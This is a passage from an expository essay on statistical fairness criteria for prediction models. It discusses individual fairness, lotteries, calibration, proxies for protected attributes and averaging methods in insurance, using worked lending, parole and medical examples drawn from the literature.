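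Fleisher next objects that the moral judgement is made in choosing the metric. He describes a university whose model favours white applicants and is highly accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, since the test may be biased and these applicants usually have less access to preparation. For each university, one can construct a metric under which its model treats similar applicants similarly. Distinguishing the fair model from the unfair one therefore requires a prior judgement about which uses of race are fair.

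Defenders can reply that the condition still helps people apply such judgements consistently once they have made them. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to criticism, and expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose it. Fleisher finds the defenders' reply promising, but points out that a principle can't define fairness if it needs judgements about fairness as an input. His objection applies equally to accuracy, because someone who measures similarity by the probability of success has already decided that success, under the conditions students now face, is what should count.

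Bothmann and colleagues consider their own approach easier to apply because people have to decide only what worthiness is, which attributes are protected and what the treatment rule should be. A metric must give a distance for every pair of applicants, and 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs. Some researchers therefore ask human judges about a sample of pairs and use an algorithm to learn the metric from their answers.

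Fleisher doubts that averaging judges' ratings removes bias. If 100 judges each make independent random errors of about 0.1, the error in their average will be about 0.01. But if they all place applicants with foreign names 0.1 too far from the best candidates, the average will still be off by 0.1. He recommends also comparing results between groups, which can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single pair of applicants.

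Sometimes no metric can exist. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee considering two applicants with the same grades and test scores. Bridget volunteers for charity, Claire wins science competitions, and the committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. If both applicants had been equally far from the ideal student at first, Claire's improvement should have put her ahead. No set of distances fits the committee's judgements, though they seem reasonable. A lender that cares only about repayment avoids this problem. But Bothmann and colleagues' single number w has the same problem when worthiness combines several values.

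### Individuals and groups

Fleisher's advice to combine individual and group criteria works only if the two are compatible. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Robert Thorndike, another researcher on testing, thought in the 1970s that they would always conflict.

Dwork and colleagues showed that the conflict depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric. They pair members of one group with members of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Under any individually fair rule, the groups' chances of a loan can differ by at most that average. Half of the owners and half of the renters have a probability of 0.9, so the distance within their pairs is zero. The other owners have a probability of 0.7 and the other renters 0.6, so the distance within their pairs is 0.1. The average is 0.05, so the groups' loan rates can differ by at most five percentage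 points. Under the best rule in the table, the rates are 20% for owners and 15% for renters. When groups are further apart, equal rates may require the lender to relax the condition between groups or change the metric.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the underlying disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers group A's test scores by an average of 100 points. It can treat a score of 1500 from group A as similar to 1600 from group B (an individual criterion) or require equal admission rates (a group criterion). If it instead attributes the gap to free choices, it can compare unadjusted scores or require calibration within groups. An applicant from group B who objects to losing a place to someone with a lower score is disputing the panel's explanation of the gap, whichever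 kind of criterion it used.

This is convincing as a claim about principles. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, also finds individual and group criteria less distinct than they seem, since Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to a group criterion. But the panel's adjustment is an average, so an applicant from group A who had private tutors gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights. The second applicant can complain of coarsening, just as the good renter did. Binns accepts that an individually fair model still generalises about people who share the same features, and suggests that machine learning may be unsuitable for decisions that truly require individual assessment.

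### When a lottery is fair

Dwork and colleagues use chance to keep treatments close together, but a lottery can also be fair in itself. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery at least gives them equal chances. If a fund has one scholarship and two students who each have a 0.9 probability of finishing the course, even perfect knowledge of those probabilities gives it no reason to prefer either. The fund would treat them equally by tossing a coin, but not by choosing alphabetically.

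Broome's argument concerns claims that are known to be equal. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, justify lotteries by uncertainty about who has more merit. Their axiom is that if there is a chance of ρ or more that A's merit equals or exceeds B's, A must also have a chance of ρ or more of being treated no worse than B. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that A is the better candidate for a job, A should get the job 60% of the time and B 40%.

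An employer that always chose A would pick the better candidate 60% of the time. With the lottery, this falls to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Singh and colleagues therefore let a policymaker require only part of the full guarantee. They also argue that always choosing the candidate who looks slightly better is not necessarily fairer. In their view, choosing an average grade of 3.91 over one of 3.90 is essentially a random choice that is easy to defend.

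Singh and colleagues admit that a lottery for a single job is fair only before the draw, because afterwards one of two equally good candidates has the job and the other has nothing. When the same candidates compete repeatedly, the results even out. Their tests involved repeated, low-stakes recommendations of films and conference papers, and high levels of fairness made the recommendations only slightly less useful to users.

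Singh and colleagues' axiom can conflict with Bothmann and colleagues' rule even when every probability is known. Suppose A would repay a loan with a probability of 0.9 and B with a probability of 0.8, and the lender can make only one loan. If worthiness is the probability of repaying, A is worthier and gets the loan. If merit is actually repaying, which Singh and colleagues' approach allows, the lender can't be sure who has more. Assuming the outcomes are independent, there is an 18% chance that only A would repay and an 8% chance that only B would. If the remaining cases, in which both or neither would repay, are split equally, A gets the loan 55% of the time and B 45%. The dispute is over whether what people deserve depends on their prospects or on what they will actually do.

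Lotteries weaken the claim that fairness needs accurate prediction, but they don't remove the need for accuracy. A lender that knows only that 50 of 100 renters are good risks could give each renter a 50% chance of a loan. On average it would refuse 25 good renters and accept 25 weak ones, making 50 wrong decisions, as many as if it refused everyone. Good and weak renters would share the risk of refusal, so each good renter would have some chance of a loan. But the 25 good renters who were refused should have received loans under the lender's rule, and only better prediction would let the lender accept all the good renters while refusing the weak ones.

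A lottery also needs accurate odds. If the evidence makes A 60% likely to be the better candidate but an overconfident model puts the figure at 90%, B's chance of the job falls from 40% to 10%. The model must estimate its uncertainty correctly, even if it can't distinguish the candidates very well.

Singh and colleagues add that requiring lotteries gives decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions. In a version of their example, a job site knows that one majority candidate has a merit of 1. It also knows that one of ten minority candidates has a merit of 1.01 and the other nine have a merit of 0, but not which one is best. A site that maximises expected merit always recommends the majority candidate and would gain only 0.01 by identifying the best minority candidate. A site that follows the axiom must recommend each minority candidate a tenth of the time, for an average merit of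 0.101. It would gain 0.909 from the same information, which would also make the fairest choice the most useful one.

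## Does fairness require calibration within groups?

Individual fairness requires an agreed similarity metric, and individual calibration requires probabilities that nobody can observe. Comparing groups is easier because it takes only scores and outcomes. But the COMPAS dispute showed that such comparisons can conflict. Black and white defendants with equal scores were rearrested about equally often, although the tool's error rates differed between the two groups. Philosophers have since asked which of these statistics, if any, must be equal across groups for a model to be fair.

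### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden looks for a prediction that is plainly fair and checks which statistical criteria it satisfies. If a fair prediction can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion. He uses coins because the fairness of real predictions about people is nearly always open to dispute.

Each person gets a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm must predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to do better, because the label is the only relevant information.

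Suppose room A ends up with 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with coins at 0.6 and 10 with coins at 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, room A gets 9 heads from the 0.75 coins and 1 from the 0.125 coins, and room B gets 6 from the 0.6 coins and 4 from the 0.4 coins.

| | Room A | Room B |
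|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those who get tails (false positive rate) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, among those who get heads (false negative rate) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Get heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Get tails, among those predicted tails | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
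| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rooms differ in every row after the first. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists from the literature. It satisfies the other, calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands heads 75% of the time in either room. The errors differ because most coins in room A clearly favour one side, while all the coins in room B are close to even. Lazar and Stone also accept this explanation. The well-known theorems about conflicts between fairness criteria concern groups with different base rates, but these two rooms have the same base rate.

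Hedden concludes that no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. His coin example gives no positive reason to require calibration. He thinks it may be required because, without it, the same score would be different evidence about a person depending on their group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Suppose another algorithm ignores the labels, gives all 40 people a score of 0.5 and predicts heads for everyone. It is calibrated in both rooms, since half of the coins in each land heads, and its error rates are the same in both. This algorithm uses no information about individual coins, yet it passes every criterion that can be computed for it, even though the best possible algorithm fails ten of the eleven.

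Hedden's question is also limited to unfairness to individuals *in virtue of* their membership in a group. He sets aside other kinds, such as marking a candidate down for poor eye contact when this has nothing to do with any group. Jonas's complaint about the misfiled payments is of that other kind, so a model could be perfectly calibrated within groups without addressing it.

### Are people like coins?

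Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept Hedden's argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times. A bank can't do this with a borrower, so its model relies on what other people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that such predictions may have to meet criteria that predictions about coins don't.

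Hedden's second version of the example partly answers them. He takes any algorithm that predicts loan defaults, supposes that each person's score equals their probability of defaulting, and assigns people to the two rooms at random. The rooms' error rates may again differ, but nobody gets a worse score because of their room. This algorithm could have learned from other people's records.

But the second version assumes individual calibration, which no real lender achieves. A real model may make more mistakes about one racial group because its features are less predictive for that group or its makers collected less data on it. The coin example rules out such causes by design. Random sorting is also unlikely to produce large differences between big groups, since two rooms of 10,000 people would nearly always contain a similar mix of risks. A wide gap between groups of that size therefore suggests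 that something other than chance has sorted them. Hedden stresses that race, unlike a room number, influences people's recorded features and their behaviour. His example shows that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates, but it could still require them in some kinds of cases.

Hedden also allows that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman uses them this way. She compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because a difference may indicate that someone is treating wrongful suspicion as less serious for one group. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In Hedden's rooms, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff in both. The ratios can therefore differ even when the algorithm is fair, but this doesn't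 refute Hellman, who treats a difference as a reason to investigate and doesn't claim that fairness requires equal ratios.

The philosopher David Gray Grant goes further. His 2023 paper is titled *Equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness*, and Hu counts him among those who want to restore the criteria that others have demoted. Equalized odds means that false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. Anyone who defends this requirement must either call the coin algorithm unfair or explain why the requirement doesn't apply to coins.

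Long reaches the same conclusion about false positive rates as Hedden, using a more everyday example. A teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and in each section 80% of the Bs she gives are correct. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A, and she gives 10 Bs, 2 of which should have been As. In section 2, 10 papers deserve an A, and she gives 20 Bs, 4 of which should have been As. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, one of the four misgraded students in section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section, because the teacher applied the same standard to both sections and would have read his paper the same way if it had been in the other pile.

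Benjamin Eva proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. The coin algorithm passes, with an average score of 0.5 in each room. Every model calibrated within groups also passes, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. But a model can track base rates without being calibrated, and Eva thinks such a model can be fair.

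His example, which Hu discusses, is an insurer that scores drivers only by their credit history. The four groups in the table are the same size.

| | Score | Accidents per 80 young drivers | Accidents per 80 old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 1/20 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad credit | 1/10 | 3 | 4 |

Old drivers with good credit are safer than young drivers with the same score, and old drivers with bad credit are more dangerous. These differences cancel out over each age group as a whole, so Eva judges that the insurer is not unfair to either group.

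Hu answers that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who pays as much as a riskier young one. She also thinks the young have a complaint, because the insurer divides them by credit history, which has no bearing on their accidents. Her reply is persuasive if an insurer owes fairness to each driver, because a discount for one old driver doesn't compensate another for paying too much.

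### When miscalibrated scores discriminate

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the scores. They test what they call between-group calibration, a weaker condition than calibration within groups. It requires people with the same score to have the same rate of the outcome in each group, but that rate need not match the score. The COMPAS scores roughly met this condition for race.

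Loi and Heitz take unfairness to mean wrongful discrimination, as defined by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, someone discriminates against a member of a socially important group by treating them worse than a non-member because of their membership. Such acts must also either leave the group worse off than others or come from hostility or a belief that its members are inferior. The definition doesn't mention calibration, so Loi and Heitz have to work out when miscalibrated scores make a group worse off.

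In the first example, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the probability of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. If all values of p are equally common, a viewer who knows p gains an average of 0.25 per film on offer.

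Suppose Ann's scores are correct but Bob's are 0.2 too high. He then also watches the films with p between 0.3 and 0.5, which he is more likely to dislike than enjoy, so his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service makes this error for men in general, men are worse off because they are men, and the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose men and women watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but p is 0.1 for the men's films and 0.4 for the women's. Each of these films then leaves the men worse off by 0.8 on average, and the women by 0.2. As with loans, a wrong score on the correct side of the cutoff doesn't harm Bob, but it may mislead viewers who have a good book to read instead, because they need a higher p before a film is worth watching.

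In the second example, a judge decides on parole using a label of "high risk" or "low risk". The figures below illustrate this with 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 35 | 14 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 10 | 16 |
| Reoffenders among all labelled high risk | 78% | 47% |

The label violates between-group calibration, since men who receive it reoffend at a much higher rate than women who receive it. But the error rates are equal. Among people who would not reoffend, the judge keeps 20% of the men and 20% of the women in prison. Loi and Heitz count only the imprisonment of people who would not reoffend as harm, so neither sex is worse off and the judge does not discriminate.

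This verdict depends on how one averages the harm. If we average over all prisoners, the judge wrongly holds 10 in 100 men and 16 in 100 women, which makes women worse off. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this alternative and show that a rule equalising these rates wouldn't have to be calibrated either.

A more serious objection is that the example may not be about scores. The judge could produce these labels from perfectly calibrated scores by using a lower cutoff for women. The miscalibration would then be in the labels, which already reflect part of the decision. Loi and Heitz reply that the label determines whether a prisoner goes free, and that a miscalibrated score with a single cutoff could produce the same labels. Either way, the judge would keep some women in prison while releasing men who were just as likely to reoffend.

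Long regards that kind of difference as unfair unless mistakes do more harm to one group than to the other. In his view, fairness requires decision-makers to weigh the risk of each mistake properly by choosing the right threshold, and they need calibrated scores to apply it. Suppose that 80% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants with a score of 8 are rearrested, and that a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. Among defendants who score exactly 8, the judge needlessly detains 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants. The effect is the same as if the scores were calibrated and the judge openly detained white defendants who scored 8 or more and Black defendants who scored 6 or more.

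Long accepts that different thresholds for different groups can be right, for example if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. Miscalibrated scores might then happen to produce the right decisions, so he doesn't claim that calibration is necessary in such cases.

Loi and Heitz ask whether a practice leaves one group worse off on average, while Long asks whether equally risky people face the same standard. Long's question is closer to what divides Jonas from Marta. If a judge detains a woman but would release a man who poses the same risk, equal error rates do not help her.

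### What does a score of 8 mean?

Hu argues that calibration within groups can't make a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, as its defenders often say it does, because each person belongs to many groups.

She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man, and to Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. Among people with this score, 80% of each group have the outcome, whether they are grouped by race, age, or both. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. With 40 men and 40 women, for example, 37 of the men and 27 of the women would have the outcome, which is 64 of 80, or 80%, overall.

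The two scores mean the same thing when judged by race and age, but not when judged by sex. If a policy denies an opportunity to everyone whose risk is at least 80%, an official can't decide whether to deny it to Emily just by knowing that the scores are calibrated by race. The official would also need to know which of Emily's groups is the right one for estimating her risk. This is the reference class problem again, and Hu argues that anyone who says the scores have "the same meaning" assumes a solution without offering one.

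COMPAS is close to a real example of this. Black and white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended at almost the same rate. But in a revised version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. An auditor looking at the same scores would therefore pass the tool when comparing races but fault it when comparing the sexes.

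Adding sex to the list of groups would not solve the problem, because any imperfect model is still miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it got wrong. In Hu's view, calibration within a few chosen groups therefore can't determine what one person's score means.

Requiring calibration in *every* group would be far too strict a standard of fairness. Even Hedden's coin algorithm fails it. The people whose coins land heads all have the outcome, but their average score is only 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. This isn't a fault in the algorithm, because nobody could have identified that group before the coins landed. It would be more reasonable to require calibration in every group that someone could identify in advance, which multicalibration attempts for the groups that analysts can list. Hu replies that adding groups helps only as far as it brings us closer to the right group for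 each person, and the kind of group that is right for Emily may not be right for Jamal.

Hu also objects to Hedden's idea of unfairness in virtue of group membership. A model that combines dozens of features doesn't score Emily *as a woman*, and poor calibration for women doesn't show that her sex is the reason her score is wrong. Sometimes it is, as when a group is so small in the data that the model has learned a pattern that fits only the majority. But an auditor can establish this only by examining how the model works and what data it learned from.

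Her argument also applies to Long's example. The judge needlessly detains 40% of the Black defendants who score 8, but that doesn't mean a particular defendant among them had a 40% chance of staying out of trouble, since his age or record may put him in a group with a different rate. Long can still say that the judge's mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants, but this is a claim about how many people suffer them.

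Hu leaves room for other defences of calibration, including its use as a diagnostic. Bothmann and colleagues use it this way when they recommend checking subgroups. If scores and outcomes clearly don't match in a group identifiable in advance, some of its members have wrong scores. Calibration within groups is therefore necessary for individual calibration, but it is far from sufficient, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

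### Redlining with calibrated scores

A lender can even use calibrated scores to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants without saying so. Black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates, but within each area Black and white applicants default equally often. The bank can therefore score people by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and the scores will still be calibrated. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

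Suppose a bank has 200 applicants from two areas, Hillside and Riverside. Their full records would divide them into good risks, with a 10% chance of default, and poor risks, with a 60% chance. Like Marta's bank, it lends when an applicant's default score is below one third.

| | Good risks | Poor risks | Default rate | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside, white | 64 | 16 | 20% | 0.2 | Lend |
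| Hillside, Black | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.2 | Lend |
| Riverside, white | 8 | 12 | 40% | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Riverside, Black | 32 | 48 | 40% | 0.4 | Refuse |

The scores are perfectly calibrated within both racial groups. Yet the bank lends to 80 of 100 white applicants and only 20 of 100 Black applicants. It refuses two thirds of the Black applicants who are good risks (32 of 48) but only one ninth of the white ones (8 of 72). If it used the full records, it would lend to 72 white and 48 Black applicants.

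The bank's prejudice costs it money. If it earns 3,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 6,000 on a default, as Marta's bank does, it can expect a profit of 120,000 euros from its loans in Hillside. It could expect 252,000 if it lent to all 120 good risks and nobody else. Corbett-Davies and Goel point to such lost profit as a sign of what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up money to avoid dealing with certain people.

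Averaging can also favour one group while keeping the scores calibrated for both. If white defendants have a low average risk, a court could give each of them that average as a score and release them all, while scoring Black defendants individually and detaining the riskiest.

Corbett-Davies and Goel note that between-group calibration, the weaker condition, would hold even if every true risk r were replaced with 1 − r. A person with a 10% risk would then score 0.9, but people with the same score would still have the same risk whatever their race. A bank that took these scores at face value would lend to the applicants most likely to default instead of the safest ones.

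Long distinguishes between imposing the risk of mistakes on people *proportionally*, which calibration helps to secure, and imposing *as little* of that risk as possible, which requires an accurate model. The redlining bank could have reduced that risk for creditworthy applicants in Riverside by reading files it already had.

All 40 of these people have the same complaint as the good renter, because the bank gave them an average score when it could have told them apart. That complaint is as strong for the 8 white applicants as for the 32 Black ones. The Black applicants have a further complaint, because the bank chose the coarse score to exclude them. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that an inexperienced analyst who forgot to include income could produce similar results. In either case, the bank could truthfully say that its model had never received anyone's race.

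## Does withholding protected attributes make a model fair?

The redlining bank left race out of its model to hide discrimination, but most people who leave out protected attributes mean well. They are following a rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel call anti-classification. Under this rule, two people whose records are otherwise identical must get the same decision, whatever their race or sex.

### Why leave the attribute out?

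The rule is easy to explain and to check. A woman refused a loan can compare her file with that of a man the bank accepted. If their incomes, debts and missed payments match, the bank has broken the rule. Leaving the attribute out also spares people an insult. A borrower who pays more because other people of her race defaulted has much the same grievance as the diner whom Basu's waiter expected to tip badly. A model compares a person with others whatever features it uses, but race differs from missed payments because societies have excluded people on the basis of race for centuries.

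Public trust is another reason to withhold a protected attribute. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, do not use race. According to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the developers feared that if the equations used race, people would conclude that race determines health biologically.

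Legal rules often favour withholding protected attributes. EU law requires insurers to set prices without regard to sex, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) note in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. In the United States, courts scrutinise government decisions that depend explicitly on race or sex. In its 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy, the Supreme Court held that race-based admissions programmes break the law if, for example, they lack sufficiently focused and measurable objectives, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*. American lawyers call treating people differently because of a protected attribute "disparate treatment", and anyone who uses a model that takes race as an input could be accused of it.

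A model without protected attributes can still face the separate charge of "disparate impact", which concerns effects. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many of its Black employees. The rule did not mention race, so it would have satisfied anti-classification. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) traced this doctrine mainly to employment and housing statutes and stressed that it covered only unjustified disparities.

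### How other features take over

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a short credit history (x = 1) or a long one (x = 0). Country of birth is a protected attribute, with a = 1 for immigrants and a = 0 for everyone else. An applicant's risk of default is

0.1 + 0.1x + 0.2a.

A short history adds 0.10 to the risk. Being an immigrant adds 0.20, perhaps because employers lay immigrants off first. Immigrants make up 80% of the applicants with short histories and 20% of those with long ones.

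The lender now deletes country of birth and fits a model to credit history alone. The model scores applicants by the average risk of their group, which is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 for those with short histories and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14 for those with long ones. The scores differ by 0.22, although credit history itself accounts for only 0.10. The remaining 0.12 is the effect of being an immigrant (0.2) times the difference in the share of immigrants between the two groups (0.8 − 0.2). Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Credit history has become a proxy for country of birth, although nobody at the lender intended it.

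The applicants who lose most are native-born people with short histories. Their risk is 0.20, but they score 0.36. A bank with Marta's threshold of one third would refuse them because their records resemble those of immigrants. Immigrants with long histories gain, because they score 0.14 when their risk is 0.30.

With more features, a model can recover the deleted attribute more fully. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) says that machine learning models effectively reconstruct it from neutral data. Deleting the proxies too would be difficult because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, nearly every feature in common use is at least partly correlated with a protected attribute. Some of those features are plainly relevant, such as education in hiring.

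Lindholm and colleagues compare two features that a health insurer might use. In some countries, a person's native language is closely correlated with race but has little effect on medical costs, so it would mainly act as a proxy for race. Diabetes is more common in some ethnic groups but also raises costs directly. Removing it would deprive the insurer of information about its customers' health, but keeping it might mean charging diabetics partly for their ethnicity.

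*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test for this problem. An analyst adds the protected attribute back to the model and checks whether the weights on the other features change. In the lending example, the weight on credit history would fall from 0.22 to 0.10. If being an immigrant had no effect of its own on default, the weight would stay at 0.10 no matter how many immigrants had short histories. Correlation alone therefore does not make a feature a proxy in this sense. The paper suggests that insurers could use the test to meet a New York requirement that they show their rating factors are not proxies for protected classes. But an insurer that has never collected the attribute cannot run the test.

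### Averaging over the attribute

Economists have proposed keeping the contested features but preventing them from acting as proxies for protected attributes. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, presented this approach as more accurate than banning such features outright. Lindholm and colleagues developed a procedure for insurance that they call essentially the same.

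The analyst first fits the model with the protected attribute included. Each person's score is then the average of the scores they would get with each value of the attribute, and everyone's average uses the same weights. If μ(x, a) is the full model's score, the two approaches differ only in those weights:

score without a = the sum over a of μ(x, a) × P(a | x)

averaged score = the sum over a of μ(x, a) × P(a).

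The first formula describes what happens when the lender deletes the column. The share of immigrants among people with the same credit history, P(a | x), enters the score even though nobody calculated it. The second formula replaces that share with the share of immigrants among all applicants. If the lender has 100 applicants with short histories and 100 with long ones, half of the 200 are immigrants. The averaged scores are then (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30 for short histories and (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20 for long ones.

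| Applicants | Number | Risk | Score without country of birth | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, immigrant | 80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Short history, native-born | 20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Long history, immigrant | 20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Long history, native-born | 80 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The gap is now 0.10, which is what credit history contributes. But the scores are no longer calibrated. Of the applicants who score 0.30, 36% will default, and of those who score 0.20, 14% will. A bank with a threshold of one third would now lend to all 200 people. With the figures from Marta's bank, it would expect to lose 600 euros on each of the 80 immigrants with short histories.

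Averaging is deliberately inaccurate. No applicant in the table has a score equal to their risk, so by the standard of individual calibration, averaging treats nearly everyone wrongly. It makes sense if the treatment rule rests on the norm that people should not bear the part of their risk that comes from being an immigrant. Under that norm, two applicants with the same credit history are equals, and averaging gives them the same score.

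Lindholm and colleagues work through an invented example in which women smoke more than men and also make more health insurance claims.

| | Claim rate, women | Claim rate, men | Rate ignoring sex | Rate averaged over sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignored sex would charge smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. Averaging reduces the difference to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent cost of smoking came from the difference between women and men. Women cause 53.6% of the claims in this example but would pay 47.8% of the total if the insurer ignored sex and 45.7% if it averaged. If women smoked less than men, ignoring sex would instead hide part of the cost of smoking.

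The averaged prices bring in enough for only 110.8 claims, but the insurer has to pay for 112. Lindholm and colleagues show that the insurer can close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%. The problem is harder when a feature completely reveals the attribute. If a recorded qualification is a degree from a girls' college, no data exist on men who hold it, so the insurer has to drop the feature or guess.

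The remedy also requires the insurer to collect the attribute it is trying to neutralise, which customers may not want to disclose. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), a companion paper by the same team, presents a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. On artificial data, it clearly outperformed the alternative of discarding everyone whose attribute is missing. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that lawmakers could require companies to collect and disclose data on protected attributes, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted features.

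Averaging still leaves a gap between the groups' scores. In the lending example, immigrants have an average score of 0.28 and native-born applicants 0.22, because more immigrants have short credit histories. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a case in which the protected attribute adds no information about claims, yet the natural non-discriminatory price still fails the three most popular group fairness criteria. If immigrants have short histories because banks used to turn them away, they may reasonably object to the remaining gap. Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not try to correct historical or current injustice. Using Bothmann and colleagues' fictitious world would go further, because in it the protected attribute has no effect on default, either directly or through credit history.

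### Sex and race in risk scores

Withholding an attribute can make scores less accurate for the people it is meant to protect. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the same COMPAS score corresponds to different risks for women and men because the tool does not take sex into account. In many places, women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal records. Suppose a judge wants to detain defendants whose risk is at least 60%. More than 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffend, but fewer than 60% of women with that score do, so the judge should detain the men and release the women, but the score does not distinguish them.

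Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges mentally discount women's scores, and that Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. Eric Loomis objected to this use of sex, but the state's Supreme Court accepted it because it makes the scores more accurate, which also benefits defendants. With accurate scores, a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, without increasing crime.

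They also notice a tension in the common advice to train models on representative data but delete protected attributes. If race and sex added nothing to a prediction, a model trained only on white men would work for everyone, given enough data. Representative data matter most when groups differ in ways that the other features do not capture, which is also when deleting the attribute does the most damage.

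In the latest large medical comparison, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen a woman for breast cancer and whether to offer extra imaging. Their data covered 931,186 American women aged 40 to 74, nearly 3.3 million mammograms and the 1,870 advanced cancers that followed.

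| Women screened every year | Black women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancers per 100,000 screenings | 83 | 30 |
| Number predicted with race | 83 | 30 |
| Number predicted without race | 51 | 39 |
| Cancers in women rated intermediate or high risk, with race | 75.3% | 6.1% |
| Cancers in women rated intermediate or high risk, without race | 47.5% | 16.7% |

Without race, the model predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred among Black women. An overall measure of accuracy would hardly have revealed this. Given a woman who developed advanced cancer and one who did not, the model with race gives the first woman the higher score 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the model without race. Among Black women alone, the model without race was slightly better at this. It ranked Black women in roughly the right order but gave nearly all of them scores that were too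 low.

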